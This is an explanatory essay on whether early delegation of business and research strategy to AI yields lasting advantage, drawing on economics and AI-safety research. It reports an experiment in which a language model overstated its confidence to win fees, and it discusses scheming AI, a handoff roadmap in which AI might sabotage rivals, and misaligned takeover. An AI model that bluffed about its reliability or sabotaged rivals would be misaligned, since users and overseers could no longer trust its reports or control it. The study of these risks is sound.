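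A numerical example in the paper shows how this can happen. Two firms make the same product at a cost of 10 per unit, and the price is 100 minus their combined output. Each can make 22.5, 30 or 45 units. These are three of the possible results, rounded to whole numbers:

| Firm A's output | Firm B's output | Price | A's profit | B's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22.5 | 22.5 | 55 | 1,013 | 1,013 |
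| 30 | 22.5 | 47.5 | 1,125 | 844 |
| 30 | 30 | 40 | 900 | 900 |

At the start, both agents expect a profit of 837 from making 22.5 units, 778 from making 30 and 534 from making 45. They both choose 22.5. The price turns out higher than they expected, so they become more confident in that choice and neither ever tries 30. Firm A could have earned 1,125 by doing so, 11 per cent more than it earns now. (The firms also see the wrong price a tenth of the time, which lowers the averages somewhat without changing the ranking.)

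The same example shows why profits can stay high. Each firm earns 1,013 while both are wrong about the larger output, but would earn only 900 if both raised output. In an ordinary cartel, firms keep prices up by threatening to punish anyone who undercuts them. These firms need no threat or agreement, because each wrongly believes that undercutting would not raise its profit. An owner who looked at the accounts would see healthy profits and accurate forecasts and conclude that delegation was working.

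But a rival can beat such a firm. Suppose A's managers take the decision back and raise output to 30, so that A earns 1,125 and B, which still delegates, earns 844. As the price drops, B's agent slowly lowers its earnings forecast for 22.5 units towards 810, once the errors in the price data are included. This is still above the 778 it has always expected from 30 units, so it keeps output at 22.5, although matching A would bring in about 900. A then keeps its lead indefinitely. If B's agent had initially expected 825 from 30 units, it would eventually have matched A, and both firms would have ended up earning 900. Neshenko and Ryall chose the starting beliefs for illustration, so the example shows that a lasting disadvantage is possible, but not how common it is.

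A firm that delegates early and profits from it can therefore still be following an inferior strategy. It may only be outperforming competitors who made bad decisions without AI, and a new firm could enter the market with a better strategy. Neshenko and Ryall expect newcomers to be the most likely challengers because they have no comfortable position to protect.

### Why managers may leave it alone

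Managers who suspect a better strategy exists could pay to look for one. Neshenko and Ryall calculate when this is worthwhile for a manager who hopes to find a cheaper way of doing business. The manager should search only if

*ηδ*ᵈ(2*ω* − 1)*s* ÷ (1 − *δ*) > *K* + *φ* + *η*(1 − *δ*ᵈ)*V*.

Here *η* is the chance that the search succeeds, *s* is the saving per year, and *δ* is the value today of a dollar next year. The market takes *d* years to settle again, and *ω* is the chance that it returns to its comfortable state instead of falling into a price war. On the right, *K* is the cost of searching, *φ* is the cost of disruption, including any retaliation, and *V* is the value of carrying on as before.

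Suppose the pump maker has a 50 per cent chance of finding a way to save $2 million a year. A dollar next year is worth 90 cents today, the market needs two years to settle, the chance of avoiding a price war is 80 per cent, and searching and disruption together cost $1 million. The left side is then $4.9 million. If the present strategy is worth $100 million, the right side is $10.5 million and the managers should not search. They should search if the strategy is worth only $20 million, because the right side falls to $2.9 million. Managers therefore have less reason to look for an improvement when the AI's current strategy is more profitable.

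The formula probably overstates the cost of searching by assuming that the firm loses all of its usual income while the market settles. A pump maker that tried Indonesia with one small warehouse would keep its Brazilian sales. But the formula probably also understates the cost by setting the loss from a price war equal to the gain from success. Neshenko and Ryall describe a price war as driving profits towards zero, which would give a firm with a lot to lose a much stronger reason not to search.

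A board would also have trouble recognising a self-confirming equilibrium. Neshenko and Ryall list three signs of one: the forecasts match the results, each choice is nearly the best one according to the forecasts, and the firm rarely tries a business model that is new to it. A system that had found the best possible strategy would also show all three.

### How far to trust the model

The model's assumptions favor AI in some respects. One is that a correct theory of what the firm will observe is among those the agent considers. Neshenko and Ryall acknowledge that without an assumption like this, learning from feedback generally can't guarantee accurate forecasts. Real systems may therefore settle on a strategy while their forecasts are wrong even for that strategy.

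The proof also sets no limit on how long the learning takes. Neshenko and Ryall write that markets can settle quickly, which is plausible for daily prices. But if a firm enters a new country only every few years, the earlier arithmetic suggests that its forecasts of such moves would stay unreliable for decades. An agent that expects little from Indonesia will avoid it from the first day, so the firm can still get stuck, but without the near-perfect forecasts it would have in the model.

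Another assumption is that the link between strategies and results never changes. In reality, Brazilian demand might collapse, the forecasts would fail, and the agent would have to reconsider its strategy. Change can therefore lead some firms to reconsider, but mainly when their current market worsens. A slump in Brazil would show up in the firm's own accounts, but the agent would miss a boom in Indonesia unless it also learned from other firms' results there.

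The most disputed assumption is that only a person can add a genuinely new business model to the catalogue. Neshenko and Ryall say colleagues object almost by reflex to the idea that people have anything to add. They argue that people can sense when their understanding of a problem is incomplete and look for what is missing, while current AI can only produce sentences saying it might have overlooked something. To support this, they cite known weaknesses of AI, such as forgetting old skills while learning new ones, needing many examples, reasoning poorly about causes and setting no goals of its own.

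Part of that evidence is a 2023 finding that AI did much worse than people on abstract puzzles designed to test reasoning on unfamiliar problems. That finding is out of date, because AI models have since become far better at such puzzles. The improvement makes it risky to base a theory of strategy on what AI can't do, even though solving puzzles is different from noticing that a firm has overlooked a kind of customer.

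The assumption is also partly a matter of definition. The catalogue contains everything the agent could ever assemble from its data, so any idea an AI produces counts as an old option, however surprising. In practice, people control the catalogue because they control the software. A firm could let an agent search for new information and add its own entries, or ask a second AI system with different training to propose some. Neshenko and Ryall note that people need no special mental powers to help, as long as they know of different things than the agent does, and by the same reasoning another AI could help too.

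The lock-in does not depend on this dispute. In the example with the two firms, the better option was in the catalogue from the start, and the agents never tried it because they expected too little from it. Even an AI that could think of any business model could still dismiss the best one. Trying options that look slightly worse on current beliefs would help, as would replacing the agent with one that starts from different beliefs. Firms that upgrade to a new AI model every few months may make such a replacement without meaning to, which is probably the best reason to doubt that the lock-in would last as long as the theoretical model implies.

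People get stuck as well. Neshenko and Ryall cite earlier research in which managers who learned only from their own results kept underinvesting in better processes. So the model doesn't, on this point alone, give a firm reason to prefer its managers to an AI. But even when delegation appears to be working, the model gives reason to doubt that it has given the firm a lead rivals can't close.

### Copying the most successful adopters

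A firm that can't learn from its own results could copy the most successful early adopter, but that adopter may not be the most skilled. Denrell and Liu showed in 2012 that the best performers often aren't the most skilled, and that those at the very top can be less skilled on average than the group just below them.

According to *A normative theory of luck* (Liu and Tsay, 2023), performance depends on skill and on how strongly early success feeds on itself, as when a popular song gets more airplay because it is popular. If people differ only a little in skill but a great deal in how strongly this feedback amplifies their early luck, the most extreme results go mainly to those with lucky starts and strong feedback. Very good results that skill alone could produce then indicate more ability than the most extreme ones.

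Suppose 1,000 pump makers delegate to AI, and one in ten has an excellent system. Half of the firms sell under long contracts, where luck matters little. Of these 500 firms, the 50 with excellent systems grow to $200 million, and the other 450 stay at $100 million. The other half of the industry sells in markets where early orders bring in more orders. A firm in these markets has a 20 per cent chance of reaching $500 million with an excellent system and a 10 per cent chance with an ordinary one. On average, 10 firms with excellent systems and 45 with ordinary ones reach $500 million, and the rest shrink. All of the $200 million firms have excellent systems, but only 10 of the 55 largest firms do, even though an excellent system doubled a firm's chance of becoming that large.

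Liu and Tsay describe a similar pattern in 8,297 acts on the US music charts from 1980 to 2008. After an act reached the top 20, its next single peaked between 40th and 45th place on average. Acts that had reached positions 22 to 30 had the best prospects for their next single. A record label that signed only the biggest stars would have been paying largely for past luck that was unlikely to recur.

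Copying the leader is not always a mistake. According to the 2012 paper's abstract, quoted in Oikofuge's blog post *Keuschnigg et al.: The Plateauing of Cognitive Ability Among Top Earners*, the result depends on whether extreme performance "could be achieved by skill or requires luck". Liu and Tsay also accept that imitating the successful can work well, partly because imperfect copies lead to useful discoveries. *Imitation versus serendipity in ranking dynamics* (2024) says only that copying top performers can sometimes backfire. For early adopters of AI, the warning against copying leaders applies most strongly in markets where a head start brings customers, data or investors, which are also the markets where people expect the largest gains from delegation.

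Firms that fail also drop out of view, and Denrell, Liu and Le Mens (2017) found that the average skill of the survivors can eventually fall as selection continues. A firm choosing an adopter to copy would do better to look for consistently good results over many decisions than for one enormous success, but such long records hardly exist for strategic decisions.

### Asking the AI how sure it is

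If a firm can learn so little from results, it might ask the AI system how confident it is and delegate only when that confidence is high. This would work well if the system estimated its reliability accurately and reported it honestly. In *The Confidence Game*, Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti (2026) study what happens when the system gains from being trusted.

In the game, a user faces a series of tasks. She can do each one herself, which takes effort but always succeeds, or pay an AI agent that may fail a fee worth less than that effort. If success is worth 100, doing the task herself takes effort worth 40, and the fee is 10, she does better by delegating whenever the agent's chance of success is above 70 per cent. The agent knows whether its chance on each task is high or low, and reports one or the other. It may be honest, or it may be strategic and care only about collecting fees.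 The user does not know which kind she has or how able it is, and she learns whether it can succeed at a task only by delegating that task.

Arghal and colleagues prove that honest reporting cannot be an equilibrium in the two-period version of this game. If the user believed that every report was honest, she would attribute any failure after a confident report to bad luck. A strategic agent could then claim high confidence on a hard task, collect the fee and lose no trust when it failed. The agent would therefore bluff, and the user's belief would be wrong. The fear of losing future fees can reduce the bluffing but cannot eliminate it. If the agent's reputation is strong enough to survive a failure and the user delegates only after confident reports, the unique equilibrium is for the agent to claim high confidence every time.

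They then put a language model in the agent's position and gave it its true chance of success, so that any false report would come from the incentives rather than poor self-knowledge. Over 100 combinations of the user's beliefs and the agent's patience, the model reported high confidence on 56 per cent of tasks it would probably fail and 98 per cent of tasks where its chances were good. In many cases it overstated its chances less than the theory predicts, apparently because it underestimated how much the user would trust it.

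The effect persisted when the model had to judge its own chances on real mathematics questions. Outside the game it was already overconfident, with an average stated confidence of 82 per cent and an accuracy of 73 per cent. Inside the game the gap grew from about 10 points to 19. Its confidence also became a worse guide to which answers were right. When it claimed to be at least 90 per cent sure, it was right 87 per cent of the time outside the game and 74 per cent inside it.

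Arghal and colleagues calculate that a user who believed the reports in the first experiment would lose 68 per cent of what she could have gained from an honest agent. A more suspicious user could recover less than a third of that loss. Scepticism cannot recover the rest, because the reports no longer show which tasks are hard and which are easy.

This result is strong evidence of what incentives can do, but weaker evidence of how AI systems behave in ordinary use, because the experiment spelled out the agent's interest in fees and most firms would not instruct their AI system that way. Arghal and colleagues reply that nobody needs to design such a motive, because training on human approval can reward a model for seeming trustworthy. It is still unclear how strongly current systems behave like this when they advise on strategy.

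The problem is probably worse for uncheckable decisions than in the game. The user in the game learns after every delegated task whether it succeeded, which restrains the agent. The pump maker won't learn whether Brazil was the right choice, so a bluff about it can hardly damage the system's reputation. The firm can and should score the system's stated confidence on sales forecasts, but honest confidence on forecasts that the firm checks is only limited evidence that the system's confidence is honest on choices the firm can't check.

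### When everyone stops checking

Checking takes time, and a firm that rarely learns anything from it will be tempted to stop. *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (Hila, 2026) models this temptation among many users as a prisoner's dilemma. Each user either checks AI output where needed or accepts it with little scrutiny. Each does better by skipping the checks whatever the others do, but everyone would be better off if all users checked than if none did. With illustrative payoffs, two users who both check get 3 each, and two who both skip checking get 2 each. If only one skips it, that user gets 4 and the other gets 1.

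Delegating also becomes more attractive as more people do it, because anyone who works differently is at a disadvantage. At the same time, results get worse as unchecked errors spread and people lose the skill to spot them. Careful users may end up delegating too, to keep pace. This could happen among pump makers if firms stopped checking AI market reports and those reports then drew on one another.

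Hila assumes the payoffs rather than measuring them, and the model allows for better outcomes if a stubborn minority keeps checking, or if institutions impose audits and require people to show where their information came from. In a market for strategic advice, such rules could keep advisers honest about the sources and forecasts behind a decision. An auditor could confirm that the Brazilian sales figures were real, but would be no better able than the firm to judge whether it should have gone to Indonesia.

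## How an early gain could become a lasting lead

Suppose an early adopter delegates well, by skill or luck, and gains from it. Its rivals can later buy the same AI system, so the gain becomes a lasting edge only if something keeps them behind after they do.

### Faster growth for a while

Two pump makers each sell $100 million worth of pumps a year. One delegates its strategy to AI and grows by 30 per cent a year, while the other keeps its managers in charge and grows by 20 per cent. After two years the first sells $169 million and the second $144 million. The second firm then buys the same AI system and also grows by 30 per cent a year. Because both firms now grow at the same rate, the first firm's sales are still about 17 per cent higher ten years later.

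The gap in dollars keeps growing, but the rival reaches any given size about seven months after the adopter does. Two years of better decisions have therefore given the adopter a seven-month lead. That lead is lasting but fragile, because a single bad year in which the adopter grows by 10 per cent instead of 30 would erase it.

The lead would be larger if the rival took longer to copy. If the adopter grew at 30 per cent a year and the rival at 20 per cent, the adopter would be 2.2 times the rival's size after ten years. The difficulty of checking strategic decisions makes early delegation a gamble, but it may also help the early adopter by slowing imitation. A rival that sees the adopter growing faster can't easily tell whether the cause is good judgment or, say, strong demand in Brazil, so it may put off delegating for years. However, any board would find it hard to ignore a gap of ten percentage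 points that lasted a decade, and a smaller gap would take longer to build a lead worth having.

### When size itself raises growth

Once both firms use the same AI, the early adopter's proportional lead widens only if being larger makes it grow faster. Many firms instead grow more slowly as they get larger. For example, a pump maker that enters the most promising countries first has only worse ones left. The exceptions include markets where early orders bring in more orders, and possibly AI research, where better AI systems help build their successors.

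Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, examines the mathematics of this feedback. A common model starts from the equation

rate of increase of *A* = *kA*ᵖ,

where *A* measures the AI's capability, *k* is a constant, and *p* describes how strongly present capability speeds up further improvement. Dividing both sides by *A* gives the percentage growth rate, *kA*ᵖ⁻¹. If *p* is 1, size makes no difference to the growth rate, as with the two pump makers. If *p* is below 1, the larger competitor grows more slowly and the smaller one gradually closes the gap in percentage terms. If *p* is above 1, the larger one grows faster and the gap widens, even though both have the same technology.

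Suppose *p* is 2 and two AI developers follow the same path, one three months behind the other. With a suitable *k*, the leader's capability after *t* months is proportional to 1 ÷ (12 − *t*) and the follower's to 1 ÷ (15 − *t*).

| Months from now | Leader's capability as a multiple of the follower's |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.25 |
| 6 | 1.5 |
| 9 | 2 |
| 11 | 4 |

The follower stays three months behind, but those three months come to matter much more. Ord therefore expects self-improving AI to widen the capability gap between a leading system and one a few months behind, and to make a winner-takes-all outcome more likely.

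In the equation, the leader's capability becomes infinite at month 12. Ord treats such a result as a sign that some limit must apply before then. He also shows that growth can outpace any fixed percentage rate without approaching infinity at a particular date, and a lead would widen under that kind of growth too. Capability can approach infinity at a particular date only if the *generation time*, which is how long one AI system takes to produce the next, shrinks towards zero. Ord expects the most explosive period to end when developers can't shorten the generation time any further.

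There is still little evidence on whether AI research will behave like this. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reviews it using the returns to research effort, *r*, which is a different number from Ord's exponent but has the same threshold. Once AI does all the research, progress speeds up if *r* is above 1 and fades if it is below 1. Ho and Whitfill estimated *r* at between 1.2 and 1.9 from the history of three fields of AI research. If *r* stayed there and nothing else got in the way, progress would be ten times as fast within about a year and a half. A three-month lead would then equal about two and a half years of progress at today's pace.

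Several things could keep an early gain from becoming a lasting lead. Researchers need computing power to test their ideas, and if the tests have to grow in proportion to the largest models, the limited data suggest that better software alone can't produce an explosion in AI progress. Developers may also run short of useful training data or find some tasks hard to automate. A training run can take three months or more, so a rival three months behind might be only one generation behind. Chan and colleagues think that the productivity gains from automation have not yet reached the level needed for an explosion, but that newer systems are probably getting close.

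Chan and colleagues warn that an intelligence explosion could turn a state's modest lead in military research or operations into a decisive one, for example in cyberspace. They add that this prospect could lead rivals to threaten or take action beforehand. A state that expected to pull ahead would therefore first face a period when its rivals had the strongest reason to stop it.

None of this yet shows that a developer gains by delegating strategy. Much of the speed-up would come from AI writing code and running experiments, where people can often check the results. A developer could automate all of that and still choose its own lines of research.

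The case for also letting AI choose what to try next gets stronger as the rest of the research gets faster. Suppose a round of research takes ten weeks, one of which people spend deciding what to try next. If an AI system made that decision in an hour, the round would be about a tenth shorter. Now suppose AI also does the other nine weeks of work ten times as fast. The round then takes 1.9 weeks if people still decide and about 0.9 weeks if AI does, so delegating the decision more than doubles the speed of research. If faster research also speeds up later research, a rival whose people still took a week to decide would fall further behind with every round.

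This is probably the best argument for the claim, but it depends on the AI having decent judgment. If fewer than about half of the AI's rounds were as useful as the ones people would have chosen, the developer would lose more from bad choices than it gained from speed. The developer would notice this quickly if each round produced a clear result, but it might not notice for a long time if the AI kept choosing experiments that worked well within a line of research that led nowhere.

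### Getting there first

Even if an early gain doesn't compound, a firm can keep its lead by preempting rivals. If delegating decisions to AI gets the firm into Brazil three months before a rival, the firm can sign exclusive contracts with the best distributors. Its edge would then last as long as the contracts, even if the rival bought the same AI the following week.

In *On the diffusion of new technology* (1981), Jennifer Reinganum analysed two rival firms deciding when to adopt an innovation that lowers their costs. A firm that adopts before its rival can earn a lot at the rival's expense, but a firm that waits can often adopt more cheaply. According to Hoppe's survey, *The Timing of New Technology Adoption* (2002), the two firms in this model adopt at different dates, and the first to adopt earns more.

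In an example with invented numbers, two firms each earn $10 million a year. If only one has the new technology, it earns $18 million and its rival earns $8 million. If both have it, they earn $12 million each. Adopting costs $100 million today, and the cost falls by about a tenth each year. With future profits discounted at 10 per cent a year, each firm would be worth $100 million if the technology did not exist. In Reinganum's model, each firm commits at the start to an adoption date, taking the other's date as given. One firm adopts after about nine years and is worth $104 million, while the other adopts after about 16 years and is worth $96 million.

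Reinganum's result depends on the firms sticking to their adoption dates. In *Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology*, Fudenberg and Tirole (1985) considered firms that can watch each other and react at once. If one firm plans to adopt after nine years, the other does better by adopting slightly earlier and taking the more profitable position. The first firm then has a reason to move earlier still, and this continues until being first is worth no more than being second.

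| | First adoption | Second adoption | Value of first adopter | Value of second adopter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firms commit to their dates | After 9.2 years | After 16.1 years | $104 million | $96 million |
| Firms can react at once | After 2.2 years | After 16.1 years | $88 million | $88 million |

The race brings the first adoption forward by seven years, to a time when the technology still costs $80 million instead of $40 million. This eliminates the whole gain from being first, and with these numbers it leaves both firms worse off than if nobody had invented the technology.

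This result weakens the case for treating a rush to delegate as evidence that early delegation gives a lasting edge. In the second row of the table, each firm is right to hurry, because it would lose if it let its rival go first at a later date, yet neither ends up ahead in value. A similar rush among pump makers could mean that early delegation is very profitable, or that the rush has already used up the benefit.

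Which of the two models fits better depends partly on what rivals can see. Hoppe points out that committing to a date at the start is equivalent to having no information about the rival's actions. Firms often can't see how much their competitors leave to AI, since a chief executive can sign a lease abroad whether a person or an AI chose the country. Secrecy could protect some of the gain from being first. Hoppe also describes work by Hendricks in which firms are unsure whether their rival can innovate, and the race to be first no longer uses up the entire gain.

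Fudenberg and Tirole found that the two-firm result does not generally carry over to markets with more firms, and that two firms may both adopt late if there is little to gain from going first. In *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, by Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, an arbitrarily small head start can sometimes make rivals give up, depending on whether a firm that is behind can jump into the lead. Riordan and Salant (1994) studied firms that can upgrade repeatedly. When the firms compete on price, a single firm makes every upgrade and stays ahead for good, but its discounted profits are zero because it spends everything it gains on keeping its lead.

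Some evidence suggests that firms adopt new technology early to beat a rival. According to Hoppe, Genesove studied American daily newspapers in the 1960s as they were switching to offset printing presses. In towns where one of two papers had closed, the survivor was less likely to buy the new press. That would fit with papers buying presses partly to get ahead of each other, though a town that had lost a newspaper may also have been a worse place to invest.

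In the basic versions of these models, every firm knows that the technology works. When nobody knows, a rival may prefer to wait and learn from another firm's result. For a firm to win by preemption, the decision it delegates must also be right. For example, exclusive contracts in Brazil are a burden if the firm should have entered Indonesia instead.

### An agent that will not back down

Delegation can also change how rivals behave, even if the AI lacks good judgment. In the earlier example, two firms each have a cost of 10 per unit, and the price is 100 minus their combined output. Each earns 900 when both make 30 units. If firm A could convince firm B that A will make 45 units whatever happens, B's best response would be to make 22.5. A would then earn 1,013 and B 506.

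A's managers would have trouble convincing B that A will make 45 units. Once B had cut its output to 22.5, A would earn more by making about 34, and B knows that. But A could hand the decision to an agent with instructions to make 45 units and no power to reconsider. If B saw that the agent could not change the plan and that A's managers could not overrule it, B would cut its output, so A would gain by giving up the freedom to change course. Economists call this *strategic delegation*.

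In *AI as Strategist*, Gans (2025) suggests that rivals may be more likely to believe a firm will expand capacity when the announcement comes from an AI strategist rather than a manager, because they expect an algorithm to follow its rules. Gans thinks this would help most when firms compete over quantities, such as factory capacity. He thinks people would keep an advantage in coming up with new products that let a firm avoid direct competition.

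The suggestion fits a simple pricing program better than today's AI models, which don't follow fixed rules and can respond differently to small changes in their instructions. A rival would also have to see what authority the AI had and believe that nobody would take it away. But most firms can switch their AI off, and a firm that replaces its model every few months would struggle to convince rivals that its agent will keep following the same strategy. To make the commitment believable, the firm would have to give up the ability to correct the AI's mistakes.

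The rival can also do the same. If both firms hand output decisions to agents committed to producing 45 units, the price falls to 10 and neither makes any profit. The firm that commits first, and visibly, can avoid this because its rival then earns more by producing less. But this restarts the race to be first, and both firms may commit before either notices what the other has done.

### What authority adds to advice

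Hope for early delegation rests mostly on AI making better choices, but a firm may be able to get those just by taking AI's advice. Gans models what formal authority adds, building on Eric van den Steen's theory, in which a strategy is the smallest set of choices that best guides all the others.

In Gans's model, a strategist who has control over a decision simply makes it. A strategist without control announces a recommendation, which the responsible manager follows with probability *ρ* and otherwise ignores. If the strategist is right with probability *s* and the manager with probability *m*, advice leads to the right choice with probability *ρs* + (1 − *ρ*)*m*. Control leads to the right choice with probability *s*. Control therefore adds

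(1 − *ρ*)(*s* − *m*).

The first bracket is the chance that the manager ignores the advice, and the second is how much better the AI's judgment is. Authority adds a lot only when both are large.

Gans compares two decisions by a manufacturer. In arranging its supply chain, for which it has plenty of data, the AI is right 90 per cent of the time and the manager 80 per cent, and the manager follows the AI's advice 85 per cent of the time. Advice then gives the right choice 88.5 per cent of the time, so control adds only 1.5 points. In choosing a new market, the AI is right 70 per cent of the time and the manager 60 per cent, but the manager follows the advice only 40 per cent of the time. Advice gives the right choice 64 per cent of the time and control adds six points. (Gans's own figures for the value of control are larger, because he values advice that a manager follows by the manager's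 confidence in it, not by the AI's.)

Giving an AI control adds least where it is most clearly better, because managers who can see this will follow its recommendations anyway. Control also adds little where there is hardly any data, because the AI has learned little. Gans expects control to be most valuable between these extremes, where the AI has become good but no one is convinced of it yet.

Strategic decisions could plausibly lie in this middle range. If they do, firms that hand over authority early will benefit from good advice that firms insisting on being convinced will reject. But the same formula can also favour leaving the manager in charge. Suppose the AI is right only 50 per cent of the time about new markets and the manager is still right 60 per cent of the time. If the manager follows the AI's advice 40 per cent of the time, the firm makes the right choice 56 per cent of the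 time, compared with 50 per cent if the AI decides. A firm that can't check such decisions can't tell whether its managers are ignoring good advice or bad advice, so it doesn't know whether giving the AI authority would help.

Control can also help by making different decisions fit together. In one of Gans's examples, a retail chain gains when a strategist matches the format of its shops to the markets it has chosen, even if the strategist knows less about formats than the people who run the shops. For the pump maker, the choice of country may matter less than having a product, warehouse and distributors that all suit the same country. But a human chief executive with enough authority can also coordinate these decisions.

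Gans calls the paper a thought experiment and admits that its starting assumption, that AI is strong on data and people are strong on judgment, has little foundation. Its assumptions about how managers respond may also soon be out of date. People used to an AI being right may follow it on everything, including decisions where it has no track record. *Types of Handoff to AIs* describes a fictional system, Safer-4, that negotiates a complex treaty with its Chinese counterpart. A human committee formally oversees Safer-4 but has stopped objecting, because it came to agree that each of its earlier objections was wrong. People have still delegated to Safer-4 in the sense used here, because its influence means it hardly needs authority.

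Gans's formula leaves out time. Advice is useful only if someone can consider it before the opportunity passes, and the argument for AI developers handing off decisions early depends on people being too slow to do that.

### The argument for an early handoff

Greenblatt and Stastny of Redwood Research expect that AI systems about as capable as the best human experts might run more than 30 times as fast as people. Such a system could do work that would take a person a month in each day it spent waiting for someone to approve its plan.

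The argument for handing off assumes a developer that needs to move fast because others are close behind. Greenblatt and Thomas Larsen later worked out this situation in a rough roadmap, which *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* condenses. In the roadmap, a responsible AI developer leads its competitors by one to 12 months and is willing to slow down for several months for safety. If it stops for longer than its lead, a less careful developer will overtake it and may build an AI system that nobody can control.

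1. The developer has far more work to do than time to do it in. It has to make increasingly powerful AI safe, work out what its rivals will do and negotiate with governments. A later reconstruction of the argument supposes that this would take people 25 to 125 years and that a dangerous rival is three months away. The work then exceeds the available time by 100 to 500 times.
2. AI could do the work in time. In the same reconstruction, AI systems think 50 times as fast as people. Replacing 1,000 people with 100,000 AI workers makes the work another 10 to 20 times as fast, and working around the clock adds a factor of three. Multiplied together, these give a speed-up of 1,500 to 3,000 times.
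3. People can't check the work at anything like that speed. Much of it is conceptual, with no test that shows whether an answer is right, so checking it properly is about as hard as doing it. Better methods of checking might allow a speed-up of ten times, but probably not 100.
4. The developer therefore has to let the AI systems act on their own judgment, which is safe only if they are trustworthy. The main fear is *scheming*, in which an AI system pretends to share its developer's goals while secretly pursuing others. Greenblatt and Stastny think that more capable systems are more likely to scheme, so the developer should hand off to systems only slightly more capable than the work requires.

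"Early" thus refers partly to how capable the systems are at handoff. A developer that delays the handoff while building stronger systems may end up with less time and less trustworthy AI. The roadmap's default advice is to stop making the systems more capable once they could do the work, spend most of the remaining lead on making them trustworthy, and leave enough time for them to finish the job. Greenblatt and Stastny guess that, if the preparation has gone well, systems given about a month's lead would have a better than 90 per cent chance of managing the risks.

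The plan is meant to manage danger from rivals and other outside threats, and profit is barely a consideration. Greenblatt and Stastny want people to keep control of long-run questions such as how the Earth should be governed. The developer uses its lead to work on safety, so under the recommended plan it will have lost most of that lead by the time it hands off. The roadmap describes several ways the AI systems might prevent a disaster. They could give rivals a method for making AI safe that takes few resources, or help bring about regulation that binds everyone, and the developer might then have no lead left. They could also outrace or sabotage the rivals, which would leave the developer very far ahead.

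The argument therefore supports an early handoff without showing that it gives a lasting competitive edge. Its premise that avoiding deference will become uncompetitive also has little support. Greenblatt and Stastny recommend full deference as probably the best strategy for a developer in a great hurry, but they say they won't argue for this in that post. Bentham's Bulldog, writing for Forethought, similarly favors a handoff on the grounds that AI systems are likely to be better than people at making hard decisions quickly during an intelligence explosion, but this is also a forecast about systems that don't exist yet.

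The figure of 100 to 500 times describes an amount of research, and strategic decisions may be only a small part of that work. Suppose people keep 20 major decisions for themselves during a three-month lead and spend a day on each, while AI systems do everything else. Even if all other work stopped on those days, the developer would lose 20 days out of about 90, which is a serious loss but far less than a factor of 100. A reader of the Redwood Research post proposed something similar, in which people would plan the broad directions and AI systems would handle the implementation. Greenblatt and Stastny doubt that leaving the highest-level decisions to people would make the handoff much less demanding. People would still have to trust an AI system if they relied on it for everything they knew about their situation.

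### Objections to an early handoff

The numbers are guesses, and the conclusion is sensitive to them. The ratio of work to lead time is 25 for 25 years of work and a 12-month lead, but 1,500 for 125 years of work and a one-month lead. If the true ratio were ten, AI systems could finish the work while people checked it. Nobody has measured how much of the work needs doing before a rival becomes dangerous, or how much of it would be unnecessary.

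Another objection is to the assumption that a handoff to scheming AI is equally bad whether it happens after one month or six. In the five months between, governments might step in, the developers might reach an agreement, or the dangerous rival might run into trouble. If each month brought a 5 per cent chance of such an event, the chance over five months would be about 23 per cent (1 − 0.95⁵ ≈ 0.23). A developer that hands control to scheming AI in the first month also loses that chance. The objection isn't decisive, because the rival could become more dangerous in the meantime, but an early handoff has to be safer than a late one to be equally attractive.

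The developer may also be less responsible than the argument assumes. Greenblatt and Stastny worry that a company would ignore its AI systems' advice to slow down, or instruct them to go as fast as possible, which would destroy much of the value of deferring to them. An AI system that is good at strategy could also help executives or officials seize power illegitimately. Human checks on the AI would do little to prevent this if those same people did the checking, and they may be the ones who decide what safeguards it has.

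It is also unclear whether suitable AI systems will exist in time. In a discussion of *AI 2040 Plan A*, a scenario for the coming years, one of its authors defended handing most problems to AI but agreed that making AI philosophically competent enough may be very difficult and may not happen by default. Greenblatt and Stastny see the same problem in companies' incentives, because customers quickly notice when AI writes bad code but have no quick way to notice bad judgment on questions without clear answers. By the time a developer wants to hand off strategic decisions, its AI systems could therefore be excellent at research but poor at strategy.

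The advice to choose weaker systems depends on the assumption that more capable ones are more likely to scheme. This is plausible but might be wrong. Some scheming may result from careless training. If more capable systems need fewer training examples, people could prepare those examples more carefully. Waiting for a stronger system would then make the handoff safer, provided the developer had time.

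A responsible leader could instead stop building stronger AI and let its rivals overtake it. The roadmap discusses this option, which would free all of the company's resources for safety research and show governments that the company took the danger seriously. It would work only if the new leader used the resulting safety methods. Greenblatt and Larsen doubt that chief executives would agree to stop, but find it quite plausible that stopping will look obviously right in hindsight.

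They also acknowledge that the most likely outcome of their own plan is arguably a takeover by misaligned AI. They recommend it for a developer that has very little time and expects a less careful rival to do worse. Their argument gives a company no reason to accept that risk if it merely expects to lose customers to a rival.

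## How rivals who wait can catch up

Rivals who wait can watch how early adopters fare before they act. They can then buy the same AI systems, or choose from better ones that have become available.

### Buying the same system

The pump maker's competitors can use the same AI model the day they decide to pay for it, because developers sell access to their public models to almost any firm. The early adopter may still have better data, or staff who have learned how to instruct the model, but it doesn't have exclusive access to the model's judgment.

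Some followers can't or don't want to buy the leading models. A government, for example, may not want its plans on a foreign company's servers. These followers can use *open-weight models*, which anyone can download and run on their own computers. Epoch AI measured how far these trail closed models, which customers can't download. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it found the last date on which the best closed model was not clearly better than that day's best open-weight model. The lag averaged four months, or six if the open-weight model had to have the higher estimated score. From January 2023 to October 2025, the lag had averaged three months.

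Other measurements give longer lags. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of six to seven months in cyber capabilities in October 2026 and about seven months on a test of reasoning about photos of half-built furniture. The UK's AI Security Institute put the cyber lag at four to seven months, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). A comparison of 17 benchmarks, *How far behind are open models?*, found a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones.

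The private tests are probably the better guide to strategy, because a developer can tune a model to a published test but not to one firm's choice between Brazil and Indonesia. Even a ten-month lag is short compared with the time between such choices. A firm that enters three new countries in a decade would usually face at most one such decision before an open-weight model caught up.

Buying access to AI helps a rival least when the early adopter is an AI developer. The measured lags compare released models, and Epoch AI points out that the leading companies sometimes hold back their most capable ones. A rival can't buy a system that a developer keeps for internal use, so the rival has to build an equivalent. The developer also makes many research decisions in ten months, and by then it may have used their results to build its next system.

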